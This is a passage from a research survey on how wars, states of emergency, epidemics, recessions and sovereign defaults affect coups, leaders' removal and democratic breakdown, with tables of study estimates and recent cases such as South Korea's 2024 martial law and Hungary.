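Civil war also makes leaders choose between guarding against coups and having an army that can fight rebels well. Many rulers guard against coups by splitting up their forces or promoting loyal officers over able ones, but these measures make the army worse at fighting rebels. Strengthening it again gives officers more means to seize power and more influence over policy. The same problem exists in wars between states, but much of the army is then at the border, while the fighting in a civil war may be close to the capital. Officers in a civil war may also believe that a new leader would either fight better or make peace.

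Civil war affects leaders' survival less than its effect on coup attempts might suggest. Goemans's estimates imply that a civil war makes irregular removal about 1.8 times as likely for a leader who has been in office for a year, but the margin of error includes no effect. Frequent coup attempts that mostly fail would produce this pattern. Some of the association between civil wars and coups may also come from datasets that count the same event as both.

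| Situation | Effect on leaders or regimes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long war between states, still going on | Fewer coups | Talmadge and Piplani |
| Defeat in war | Irregular removal about 8 to 18 times as likely, mostly within a year | Goemans; Chiozza and Goemans |
| Victory or draw in war | No clear change in irregular removal | Chiozza and Goemans |
| Costly war | More violent regime change from within | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues |
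| Civil war | More coup attempts, with a lower success rate | Bell and Sudduth |

### The wars of 2025 and 2026

Most leaders in recent wars have fared much as the older rates would suggest. Russia's Vladimir Putin and Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelensky were both still in office in February 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, both declared victory, and both prime ministers stayed in office. Pakistan promoted its army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal that month. In November its parliament amended the constitution to put Munir above all three services and give him lifelong immunity from prosecution. This fits Goemans's argument that officers who gain prestige in a war can become more powerful without a coup.

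Thailand lost a prime minister over its border conflict with Cambodia, but through a regular legal process. In August 2025, a month after five days of fighting, the Constitutional Court removed Paetongtarn Shinawatra because of a leaked phone call with Cambodia's former leader, Hun Sen.

The exceptions are two leaders whom foreign forces removed within two months of each other. On 3 January 2026 American troops seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and took him to New York to stand trial. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, replaced him. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, had survived 12 days of Israeli and American bombing in June 2025, but American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026. Iran's clerics chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him.

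From 1919 to 2003, foreign forces removed a leader about once every two years. Two recent cases are too few to show that the rate has risen, especially since their drama makes them likely to be singled out. Unlike in older cases such as Amin's, no army occupied the capital, and in both countries the successor came from the same ruling group. Precise strikes and raids may therefore raise the probability of a leader's removal more than that of regime breakdown.

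The older figures on exile may be out of date too. Leaders who had presided over mass atrocities once went abroad at much the same rate as other leaders, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018). Now they have to fear that a host country will eventually hand them over for trial. Some can still find a protector, as Syria's Bashar al-Assad did in Moscow when rebels took Damascus in December 2024. Giving up office has become more dangerous for those who cannot, which gives them a reason to keep fighting. Goemans had earlier argued that Germany's and Russia's leaders fought on in the First World War, even though they knew they were losing, because they feared what would happen to them after a defeat. If more leaders now reason like this, fewer will leave early, and wars will last longer and do more damage to the regime that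 eventually loses.

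## Records of emergency powers and epidemics

The records of war mostly concern leaders who lose office, but a crisis can also leave a leader with more power. The simplest legal way to get it is to declare a state of emergency, which lets the government do things the law normally forbids. Epidemics have become a major reason for such declarations. In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 125 national governments that declared an emergency over Covid-19.

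### What a state of emergency permits

About 90% of the world's constitutions contain rules for emergencies. Most of these rules let the executive restrict movement, ban demonstrations and strikes, and censor the press. Police can often search homes without a warrant, the army can operate inside the country, and in many countries the head of state can rule by decree. Some constitutions also protect the government from removal. Armenia's 1995 constitution, for example, banned votes of no confidence during an emergency.

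Martial law is the most drastic form of emergency power, in which soldiers take over some of the work of police, courts or civil administration. *Defining martial law* (2026), which introduces the EmPower dataset, describes martial law as widely used but poorly understood.

A government may also draw on powers outside the constitution. Underwood (2021), in *Emergency Law Responses and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, distinguishes emergency powers based on the constitution, those based on ordinary laws and those with an unclear legal basis. Bjørnskov and Voigt code only the constitutional text. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, introduced a broader dataset for democracies, which covers their formal emergency rules from 1800 to 2012. Rooney's thesis, *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict*, draws on 147 constitutions, more than 500 amendments and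 many ordinary laws.

The table gives Bjørnskov and Voigt's figures for the rules that matter most to a leader seeking power. The earlier year is 1950 or 1979, depending on when the data begin.

| Rule in the constitution | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| Someone else must approve the declaration | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
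| Emergency has a time limit, and the legislature must agree to extend it | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| Nobody may dissolve the legislature during an emergency | 4% (1979) | 15% (2017) |
| Government may suspend rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |
| Some rights remain protected | 5% (1979) | 26% (2010) |

Constitutions have increasingly given one person the power to declare an emergency, while checks on what follows have become more common. Still, nearly two-thirds of constitutions do not have both a time limit and a legislative vote on extensions. In the Roman republic, emergency rule ended automatically after six months. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman has proposed requiring a larger parliamentary majority for each extension, so that an ever smaller minority could end the emergency.

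Constitutions have also widened the grounds for declaring an emergency. By 2017, 49% named war or aggression, up from 32% in 1950, and 38% named disasters, up from 7%. Only 8% named an economic emergency. About a quarter named "general danger", which a government would probably have to use to declare an emergency over AI.

Bjørnskov and Voigt score six features of these rules from 0 to 1 and average them into an index, where 0 means the tightest limits on the executive and 1 means no effective limits. Suppose a head of government can declare an emergency alone (1), on grounds of internal security (1), without anyone's approval (1). The government may then suspend some rights (0.67), but it may not dissolve parliament (0), and it may not censor the press or seize property without compensation (0). The index is 3.67/6, or 0.61. The first three scores measure how easy it is to declare an emergency,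 and the last three measure how much power the government gains from it.

Ghana's constitution scored 0.14 at independence in 1957, and its 1969 constitution scored 0.51. Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71. But the average is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, so the written rules can't be the main reason emergencies do more damage in some countries than in others.

### How often democracies decline during an emergency

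The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney combined V-Dem's democracy scores with two sources on declared emergencies for 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They compared how often democracy declined with and without an emergency, adjusting for economic development, inequality and other factors. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) estimated that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under an emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), estimated 75%.

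Both editions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the change probably comes from the statistical model or the coding of emergencies and declines. The estimate is sensitive to such choices. A relative risk of roughly 1.6 to 1.8 is a fair reading of the two editions together.

The 75% increase is far below the eightfold increase in irregular removal after a lost war, though the two figures concern different events. The absolute risk depends on how often democracies decline in normal times. Lührmann and Rooney report 54 cases of substantial decline or breakdown over about 40 years in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). The sample of 60 countries over 43 years contains at most 2,580 country-years. If all 54 cases belong to it, declines began in at least 2% of country-years, and in more if some countries were democratic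 for only part of the period. If the normal yearly risk is 3%, a 75% increase raises it to 5.3%, and the risk over a two-year emergency rises from 5.9% to 10.2%.

Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in the collapse of democracy. Judging whether emergencies make collapse more likely requires the same figure for declines without an emergency. If most of those also ended in collapse, emergencies made little difference once a decline had begun.

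### Do emergencies cause the decline?

A state of emergency lets a leader jail opponents and close newspapers while appearing to follow the law, and a real threat gives the public a reason to accept these measures. Lührmann and Rooney also point out that an opposition that wins power may keep the emergency rules while it establishes itself.

Leaders who already want to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies, so declines could be more common in emergency years even if emergencies don't cause them. Suppose one leader in ten has this aim. The yearly risk of decline is 10% under leaders with this aim and 1% under others, with or without an emergency. Leaders with this aim have an emergency in force in 40% of years, and others in 20%. Declines will then begin in 2.6% of emergency years and 1.7% of other years. The first rate is 56% higher, close to Lührmann and Rooney's original estimate.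 Adjusting for development and inequality would not remove the difference, because neither measures what a leader intends.

Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* provides a partial test by separating emergencies by cause. In consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018, democracy tended to decline with emergencies declared over domestic man-made events, but not with those declared over natural disasters. Leaders can exaggerate a riot more easily than they can invent an earthquake, so an emergency after an earthquake is less likely to reflect an existing plan. The result suggests that much of the association between emergencies and democratic decline comes from leaders' intentions or from the unrest itself. It doesn't show that emergency powers are harmless, because an emergency after a flood is often short and confined to one region.

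A natural disaster can also help a leader who is ready to use it. In September 1930, weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic, a hurricane wrecked the capital. Trujillo declared martial law and imposed emergency taxes. He ruled until 1961.

The rules on emergency powers may themselves help cause crises. Rooney argues in a thesis that leaders who can gain strong powers in an emergency have a reason to invite one. If so, leaders are partly responsible for some of the crises that seem to endanger democracy.

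The 2019 edition's subtitle called emergencies both a symptom and an accelerator of decline, which still seems the best description. The estimate of 1.6 to 1.8 is useful as a warning sign, but the effect of the emergency itself is probably smaller and probably depends on who is in office and who can stop them. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

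### Turkey, South Korea and the United States

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study describes how emergencies weakened democracy in Turkey, South Korea, Hungary, India and Venezuela. All five were stable democracies that later declined substantially. Because the researchers chose countries where democracy had declined, their study can show how leaders use emergencies but not how often emergencies weaken democracy.

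In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in July 2016. The government jailed more than 40,000 people whom it accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and shut down 1,500 civil groups, according to Good Authority. In 2017, while the emergency was still in force, Turkey held a referendum that replaced its parliamentary system with a presidential one. The government had tightened its control of courts and media before the coup attempt, so the emergency accelerated an existing decline. Parliament had to approve each extension, but Erdoğan's party and its allies had enough votes, and the emergency lasted two years.

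The opposition held a majority in South Korea's National Assembly when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He banned political activity and sent soldiers to the assembly and the election commission. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the assembly demands it. Crowds gathered outside, parliamentary staff blocked the soldiers, and enough members got into the chamber to vote against the declaration within about three hours. Yoon withdrew it before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

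The legal rule mattered in Seoul because the opposition could win the vote, but it would have been useless if soldiers had cleared the chamber first. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes the self-coup's failure to hesitation within the security forces as well as to the crowds and the staff. The self-coup might have succeeded under the same constitution if the troops had been more determined.

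In the United States, President Donald Trump declared an emergency over the trade deficit in April 2025 and used a 1977 law to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, although the constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, so in practice opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. Trump vetoed such a resolution in 2019, after declaring an emergency to pay for a border wall. This is nearly the opposite of Ackerman's proposal, because it lets a minority in one chamber keep an emergency going. In February 2026, about ten months after the tariffs began, the Supreme Court ruled that the 1977 law did not authorize them.

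Court review after the fact can limit a leader who obeys court orders, but it is much less effective against one who can replace the judges or hold a referendum before they rule.

### Economic crises and changes made from inside the government

Leaders can also change a regime without declaring an emergency. In *Economic crisis and regime transitions from within*, Djuve and Knutsen (2024) used the Historical Regimes Data, extended to 2018, to examine whether economic crises lead to regime changes that incumbents make or help to make. In theory, a crisis could give leaders an excuse to take powers they already wanted, or it could strengthen the opposition until the government makes concessions, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

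Djuve and Knutsen found systematic evidence that self-coups and other guided changes that did not liberalize the regime were more likely in a crisis. Djuve describes this effect as relatively strong. They found no systematic relationship between crises and guided liberalization.

Crises can push a country toward autocracy, as in Peru, or toward democracy, as in Zambia. Peruvians elected Alberto Fujimori president in 1990, during an economic collapse, and two years later he shut down Congress in a self-coup. In Zambia, years of crisis strengthened the opposition to President Kenneth Kaunda, who allowed multiparty elections in 1991 and lost them. Djuve found that cases like Peru's were much more common. This counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's account as a general rule, although an analysis of such rare events could easily miss a few real concessions.

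The earlier study by Djuve and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Slow growth predicted regime breakdown in general, but Djuve reports that the only predictor of guided democratization in their models was having a partly democratic regime.

The dataset counts more than illegal seizures of power as self-coups. It also includes the abolition of presidential term limits outside fully established autocracies, laws that severely restrict the opposition, and fraudulent elections in countries that had held fair ones. Many of these are executive aggrandizement, and some are legal. The finding therefore applies to a range of power grabs, not only to cases like Fujimori's.

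The risk also varies greatly between countries. Djuve found that incumbents were most likely to take over where courts and legislatures constrained them moderately. Leaders have little reason to change the rules when constraints are weak, and little chance of doing so when they are strong. On V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, takeovers in the narrow sense happened only in countries that scored below 0.75. Established democracies thus have a very low historical base rate of such takeovers, even in a crisis, but this is less reassuring for a democracy that has already fallen below that level.

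Protest affects the direction in which incumbents change a regime. Djuve and Knutsen (2025), in *Citizen Action and Elite Responses*, studied opposition movements from 1900 to 2019. After sustained nonviolent movements, incumbents guided regime changes of every kind, including democratization. After violent movements, they typically guided only changes that did not liberalize the regime. Leaders facing violence may find it easier to justify repression, but movements may also turn violent because the leader is already unwilling to compromise.

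### Cholera, influenza and Ebola

Epidemics before Covid-19 often led to riots, but in the best-known cases few governments fell because of disease. The cases below cannot provide a base rate, because historians pay more attention to epidemics with dramatic politics.

Cholera spread across Russia in 1830 and 1831. In June 1831 a crowd in St Petersburg stormed a cholera hospital and killed doctors, whom many people suspected of poisoning the poor. Soldiers restored order, and Tsar Nicholas I ruled until 1855. The disease reached Paris in March 1832 and killed the prime minister, Casimir Périer, that May. In June the funeral of another victim, the popular general Jean Maximilien Lamarque, turned into an armed uprising. The army defeated it within two days, and the monarchy lasted until the revolution of 1848. Cholera returned in the late 1840s but reached Paris and Berlin after their revolutions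 had begun, so it cannot have started them.

The deadliest wave of the 1918 influenza came in the last months of the First World War. The German and Austro-Hungarian monarchies fell that November, but both had just lost the war. Britain, France and the United States suffered the same epidemic and kept their regimes. British rule continued in India, which probably lost more people to influenza than any other country. Defeat explains which regimes fell much better than influenza does, though influenza may have weakened armies and governments that were already failing.

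Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. In August 2014 Liberian soldiers fired on people protesting against the quarantine of West Point, a slum in the capital, and a teenager died. The next month, villagers in Womey, in southeastern Guinea, killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about the disease. All three countries' presidents stayed in office throughout the epidemic, but with only three cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rate at which governments fall during such epidemics runs from 0% to about 70%. Guinea's president, Alpha Condé, won re-election in 2015, and soldiers overthrew him in 2021 after a dispute over a third term.

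In these cases unrest began within weeks or a few months of the disease's arrival, often as resistance to quarantine or to health workers. Governments can usually suppress or appease local anger of this kind. To bring down a regime, an epidemic would probably also have to damage the army, the state's finances or the loyalty of officials.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 is the best-documented epidemic but a poor natural experiment. It reached nearly every country within months, leaving researchers no unaffected countries for comparison. Countries did differ in how many people died and how their governments responded, but the response was a political choice, and governments that were already repressive could be expected to choose harsher measures.

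In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020) rated the danger to democracy in April 2020 using nine types of violation, including censorship, discrimination, abusive enforcement and new executive powers without a time limit or oversight. One severe violation was enough for a high-risk rating. Of the 129 countries rated, which excluded closed autocracies, 48 (37%) were at high risk, 34 (26%) at medium risk and 47 (36%) at low risk. The low-risk group shows that many governments could respond to the pandemic without violating democratic standards. Lührmann and colleagues single out Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as democracies that contained deaths well in the first months.

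These ratings are predictions, not observed cases of decline. They also partly reflect conditions before the epidemic, because Lührmann and colleagues raised a country's rating by one level if its democracy had declined substantially over the previous ten years. V-Dem had identified 26 such countries, including Turkey, Poland and the United States. Raising their ratings is sensible for a warning system, because those countries may be more vulnerable, but it makes the index unsuitable for measuring the epidemic's own effect.

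The same problem affects comparisons over time. In *How democracy could become one of the pandemic's lasting victims*, Calcea (January 2021) reported research suggesting that the world had become more autocratic since the epidemic began. But about a third of the world's people already lived in countries where democracy was declining, so some of that shift would probably have happened anyway.

Few governments clearly fell because of Covid-19. In the two years after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March 2020, soldiers carried out at least six successful coups: two in Mali and one each in Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan and Burkina Faso. That number is high, as coup attempts, successful or not, have averaged about two a year since 2010. But the officers mostly blamed insurgencies, corruption or disputed elections. Five of the six coups were in Africa, which reported far fewer Covid-19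 deaths than Europe or the Americas, where no coup succeeded. Lost income may have contributed to some of the coups, but the number of deaths does not explain where they happened.

The leaders who most clearly lost office because of an epidemic left under the established rules. Mongolia's prime minister, Ukhnaagiin Khürelsükh, resigned in January 2021 after protests over the treatment of a mother with Covid-19 and her newborn baby. Slovakia's prime minister, Igor Matovič, stepped down that March after secretly arranging to buy a Russian vaccine. In both countries the ruling party stayed in government and the regime survived.

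More leaders used the epidemic to increase their power than lost office because of it. Besides Tunisia's self-coup, the best-known case is Hungary. On 30 March 2020 its parliament allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree indefinitely and set prison terms of up to five years for spreading false information about the epidemic. The government formally ended this arrangement in June but soon declared further emergencies, over Covid-19 and later over the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute found that the government had used successive emergencies since 2015 and had often applied the powers to unrelated matters. Democracy in Hungary had already been declining since 2010, and Orbán's government used Covid-19 as a new excuse to increase its power.

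Repression during an epidemic does not always lead to a lasting concentration of power. Lührmann and colleagues report that police in Kenya killed at least 12 people in the first weeks of enforcing Covid-19 curfews. Two years later, Kenya held a competitive presidential election, and the outgoing president's preferred candidate lost.

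## Country-by-year comparisons of income and recession

Recessions are far more common than lost wars or epidemics, so researchers can study them across thousands of country-years. They agree that democracies fall more often in poor countries than in rich ones, but disagree about whether wealth is the reason and how much danger a recession adds.

### How the comparison works

Each row of data describes one country in one year, with its income per head, its growth rate and whether its regime broke down the year after. The usual statistical model, called a logit, has the form

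ln(odds of breakdown next year) = a + b × growth + c × ln(income) + other factors

If b, the coefficient on growth, is −0.03, a growth rate ten percentage points lower multiplies the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Djuve and colleagues' other factors include population, the level of democracy and the regime's age.

Researchers often let the intercept a differ from country to country. The model then compares Bolivia in a bad year with Bolivia in a good year, rather than with Sweden. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant in a country, such as its geography or colonial past, even if nobody has measured it. Letting a differ from year to year as well removes the influence of events that affect all countries alike, such as the end of the Cold War. Neither control removes the influence of things that change over time within one country, such as the arrival of a corrupt president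 who ruins the economy and offends the army.

In a worldwide depression, year controls also remove the effect shared by all countries, so b reflects only the difference between countries that suffered more and those that suffered less. Such studies may therefore understate the danger of a global shock.

### Income and the fall of democracies

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi 1997) covers 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and excludes six that drew at least half their income from oil. The table groups the paper's counts by the previous year's income per head, in 1985 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

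| Income per head | Years of democracy | Democracies that fell | Yearly rate | Yearly rate at which autocracies became democracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 334 | 12 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 220 | 3 | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | 3.3% |

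The only breakdown above $6,000 in per capita income was Argentina's 1976 coup. Argentina's income the year before was $6,055, or roughly $18,000 today after adjusting for American inflation. The $6,055 figure became the best-known number in this literature because *Democracy and Development* (2000) reported no breakdown in any richer democracy.

No democracy with income above the threshold had broken down by 1990, but this does not guarantee that none will. Zero breakdowns in 619 country-years is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 0.6%, or 6% over a decade. The upper limit could be higher, because this calculation treats each year as independent although the same few countries appear repeatedly. At least one arguable exception has occurred since 1990. By 2020 V-Dem no longer classed Hungary as a democracy, although its inflation-adjusted income was about twice the threshold. Hungary's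 decline came through executive aggrandizement, which a count of coups and closed parliaments would miss.

*Democracy and Development* also found that democracies broke down at a rate of about 5% a year when income per head was falling and about 1.5% when it was rising. Poverty accounts for part of the difference, since poor countries have more recessions and more breakdowns. Bernhard, Nordstrom and Reenock (2001), in *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival*, summarize Przeworski and Limongi's results for shrinking economies by income. The poorest democracies could expect to last nine years (a yearly risk of breakdown of about 11%) and middle-income ones 20 years (about 5%), while none of the wealthy ones broke down.

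### Does income itself protect democracy?

*Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) argues that being poorer than usual does not make a democracy more likely to fall. The paper compares democracies from 1955 to 1990 by income and looks for coups five years later. Democracies below the world's average income had more coups than those above it. But after allowing for the worldwide trend, democracies that were poorer than their own average had no more coups than those that were richer than their own average. In the full models, a country's income relative to its own average also did not predict moves towards or away from democracy, either from 1960 to 2000 or from 1875 to 2000.

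One explanation is that history made some countries both rich and democratic. Among former colonies, the constant differences between countries that remain in a model of income and democracy are strongly related to how many European settlers died of disease, how densely populated the place was before colonization, and how tightly the law constrained the executive at independence. Evidence from Latin America somewhat supports the idea that income matters less than it seems. *Level of Development and Democracy* found only a modest effect of income there between 1945 and 1996, with democracies surviving in poor countries and failing in fairly rich ones.

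Boix (2011), in *Democracy, Development and the International System*, reports that income alone correctly predicts whether a country is democratic in 76% of cases after the Second World War, 85% between the wars and 91% before 1914. These figures overstate how well income predicts democracy, because when democracies are rare, a model can score well by predicting autocracy in almost every case.

A better objection is that comparing a country only with itself discards most of the evidence, because income changes slowly and a rich democracy that has never failed offers no contrast at all. *Income and Democracy (2009)*, which defends country controls, concedes that they do not remove every bias from omitted causes. In the long series that Djuve and colleagues use, doubling income lowers the odds of breakdown by about 12% with controls for world region and 11% with controls for each country.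 The estimate barely changes, but with country controls its margin of error widens to include zero. This looks more like a loss of precision than the absence of an effect, though the figures cover autocracies as well as democracies.

The breakdown of democracy may also lower income. *Democracy in Decline* estimates that losing democracy lowers income per head by about 1.5% on average, and by 4% to 6% after two decades. This effect is far too small to explain the difference between a country at $1,000 and one at $7,000. Income remains one of the best predictors of whether a democracy will last, but it is much less certain that a democracy becomes safer soon after it grows richer.

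### How much a contraction adds

Djuve and colleagues estimate a growth coefficient of −0.015 from 1789 to 2014 and −0.042 from 1946 to 2013 for regimes of every kind. They do not state the units, but only percentage points make sense. If they had entered 10% growth as 0.10, a ten-point drop in growth would change the odds by 0.15%, an effect too small to detect in 16,435 country-years. The table shows what the coefficients imply when growth is ten percentage points lower, such as −8% instead of 2%.

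| Sample | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 95% interval | A 5% yearly risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1789–2014, region controls | −0.015 | 1.16 | 1.05–1.29 | 5.8% |
| 1789–2014, country controls | −0.012 | 1.13 | 1.01–1.26 | 5.6% |
| 1946–2013, region controls | −0.042 | 1.52 | 1.04–2.24 | 7.4% |
| 1946–2013, using the Geddes data | −0.046 | 1.58 | 1.05–2.39 | 7.7% |

These multipliers are much smaller than the threefold difference in *Democracy and Development*, even though a ten-point contraction is far worse than an ordinary recession. The threefold figure does not adjust for poverty and covers only democracies. Errors in the growth figures for earlier centuries probably also pull the long-run estimate towards zero. Djuve and colleagues divide the record into four periods, and growth is a statistically clear predictor only in 1913 to 1995. The estimates for the other three periods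 have the same sign but are too imprecise to be conclusive.

These coefficients come from the 2018 working paper. The 2020 article by Djuve and colleagues reports the same pattern, again clearer in some periods than in others.

A country's institutions matter far more in this model than its growth rate. In the long-run estimates, the odds of breakdown are about 18 times as high for a regime that scores 0.3 on V-Dem's electoral democracy index as for one that scores 0.9 and has the same income, growth, population and age. An established democracy in a severe recession is therefore much less likely to break down than a half-democratic country in a boom.

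### Coups, uprisings and other endings

Djuve and colleagues also ran the model separately for each of four ways a regime can end. The table shows their results converted into odds, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| How the regime ends | Growth ten points lower | Income doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | 1.09 (1.03–1.16) | 0.86 (0.71–1.05) |
| Popular uprising | 1.16 (1.01–1.34) | 0.63 (0.48–0.83) |
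| War between states | 1.15 (1.00–1.33) | 1.11 (0.77–1.60) |
| Change guided by the incumbent | 0.90 (0.82–1.00) | 0.99 (0.84–1.16) |

Slow growth predicts both coups and uprisings. Low income clearly predicts only uprisings, but the estimates for uprisings and coups are so imprecise that the difference between them could be due to chance. In the result for war, the causation may be reversed, since a country losing a war is likely to have a shrinking economy before it surrenders. The last row leaves out self-coups, which Djuve and Knutsen later found to be more likely in a crisis.

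In *Income Growth and Revolutions*, Knutsen (2014) found that slow growth made both attempted and successful revolutions more likely in 150 countries from 1919 to 2003. Higher income seemed to discourage attempts, but this result was not robust and may have been due to oil income in particular. Knutsen also tested an old theory that revolutions follow a long boom that ends abruptly. Revolutions were more common after that pattern, but mostly because of the slump, with the earlier boom adding little.

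*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* reports a larger effect for coup attempts. In autocracies, a recession in the previous year raises the probability of an attempt by 47% on average, so a yearly risk of 5% would become 7.4%. This is compatible with the 1.09 in the table, which covers only coups that ended a regime, because a recession could produce many more attempts but only a few more breakdowns.

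### Why the effect varies

Krishnarajan's *Economic Crisis and Regime Breakdown* (2018) lists dozens of statistical studies, and almost equal numbers do and do not find that economic crisis destabilizes regimes. One reason may be that most use annual growth. If an economy shrinks from 100 to 90 and then grows to 94, the second year counts as good, though people are still poorer than before the decline. When Krishnarajan reran Kim's study of coups with other measures, long slumps and high inflation had the strongest effects, and brief shocks mattered less. This fits poorly with the theory that plotters strike during short crises because control of the state will soon regain its value. The theory could still hold if officers expect even a slump of several years to end.

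How much a weak economy threatens a regime may also depend on its elections, revenue and institutions. In 128 countries with at least minimally contested elections between 1952 and 2013, Krishnarajan and a coauthor found that elections held in a weak economy raised the risk of a coup attempt for two or three years, while elections in a strong economy lowered it. Elections seemed to affect this risk through protest in democracies and through repression in autocracies. Since 1875, autocrats with revenue from oil or other resources were less likely to be removed irregularly in a crisis, probably because they could keep paying soldiers and borrowing abroad. Competent bureaucracies gave democracies similar protection. Bernhard and colleagues found that, among democracies from 1919 to 1995, systems that concentrated power in a parliamentary majority withstood contractions better than presidential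 systems with many parties, and that the reverse was true in periods of growth.

Studies disagree about how the Cold War affected the link between recessions and regime breakdown. Krishnarajan argues in *Economic Growth, The Cold War, and Coup Attempts* that American and Soviet aid let governments keep paying their supporters during recessions, so slow growth became dangerous only after the aid ended. The coup estimates of Djuve and colleagues fit this fairly well. Growth ten percentage points lower multiplies the odds of a regime-ending coup by 1.05 in 1962 to 1981, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and by 1.35 in 1981 to 2014. But Krishnarajan's later work on the irregular removal of autocrats found that crises mattered much less after the 1960s. The two results concern different events, and coups could have become more sensitive to recessions while other kinds of removal became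 less so. One of the patterns may also be due to chance, because breakdowns are rare and researchers who test many conditions will find some that only appear to matter.

### Rich democracies in deep recessions

The United States lost more than a quarter of its output in the 1930s, but its regime survived. Krishnarajan names 17 democracies that survived the interwar period, including Britain, France, Canada, Sweden and Czechoslovakia. But about half of Europe's democracies broke down in the two decades after the First World War, including Germany, which had one of the continent's more developed economies when Hitler took power in 1933.

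The $6,055 threshold cannot explain which democracies survived the Depression. By Przeworski and Limongi's figures, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway still had incomes below $5,000 in 1950, and they were presumably no richer at the worst point of the Depression. After 1950, democracies at that level of income fell at a rate of 1% to 4% a year. A democracy's age may have mattered more than its income. Most of the survivors had held competitive elections for decades, whereas Germany's republic was 14 years old when it fell. However, Czechoslovakia and Finland survived despite also being new democracies.

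The democracies that survived deep recessions after 2008 were richer than earlier survivors. Greece lost about a quarter of its output in five years and Latvia about a fifth in two, and both remained democracies. Rich democracies have had too few recessions this deep to rule out a substantial risk of breakdown. Even if there had been 20, a generous count, and no breakdowns, the 95% interval for the chance of breakdown per recession would run from 0% to 17%.

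Hungary's case suggests that the studies may also test for damage too soon after a recession. Its economy shrank by more than 6% in 2009, and the next year voters gave Orbán's party the two-thirds majority that it used to rewrite the constitution. The party then in government was already unpopular for other reasons, so the recession was at most one cause of its defeat. Hungary took most of a decade to drop off V-Dem's list of democracies, so a model that tests for breakdown one year after a recession would record no effect.

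## Before-and-after studies of default, currency collapse and hyperinflation

Government defaults and currency collapses usually have known dates, unlike recessions, so researchers can count how many leaders lose office in the months that follow. Leaders and finance ministers lose office more often after such crises, but most of them seem to leave legally, and some of the best-known estimates are too high.

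### Lining up countries by the date of the crisis

Economists call a before-and-after study an event study. They treat the date of each crisis as day zero and calculate the share of leaders who leave office within, say, six months. They compare this share with turnover in other six-month periods, either in the same countries or in countries that had no crisis.

The result depends on the date a study uses for the start of the crisis. Argentina's president, Fernando de la Rúa, resigned during riots on 20 December 2001, and a successor announced the country's default three days later. A study that works in calendar years would count this as a change of leader in the year of a default, even though he resigned before the default was announced.

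Governments also influence when a default happens. *The Costs of Sovereign Default* (Borensztein and Panizza, 2009) explains why leaders put it off. Suppose defaulting now would cost the country 10 units and defaulting later would cost 15. An emergency programme that might avert default is worth trying only if its chance of success is above one in three. A leader who would also lose an office worth 15 units compares a loss of 25 now with a loss of 30 later, and will try the programme if its chance of success is above one in six. By the time such a leader defaults, the economy has often suffered considerable damage, and an event study may attribute the political effects of that damage to the default.

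### How many leaders lose office

*Contractionary Currency Crashes in Developing Countries* (Frankel, 2005) provides the standard figures on currencies, covering 188 crashes in 103 countries from 1971 to 2003. It defines a crash as a case where a currency lost at least 25% of its value in 12 months, fell at least ten percentage points faster than in the year before, and had not crashed in the previous three years. The study counts time from the day after the devaluation. Borensztein and Panizza applied a similar method to default, meaning a failure to pay on time or an exchange of old debt for new debt on worse terms. In the table, "economic official" means the country's governor at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), usually the finance minister or the head of the central bank.

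| Crisis and office | Study | Period | Normal turnover | After the crisis | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency crash, national leader | Frankel | 6 months | 11.6% | 19.1% | 1.6 |
| Currency crash, national leader | Frankel | 12 months | 21% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Currency crash, economic official | Frankel | 12 months | 35.8% | 58.3% | 1.6 |
| Any default, economic official | Borensztein and Panizza | 12 months | 19.4% | 25.7% | 1.3 |
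| Default on bonds, economic official | Borensztein and Panizza | 12 months | 19.5% | 40.0% | 2.1 |

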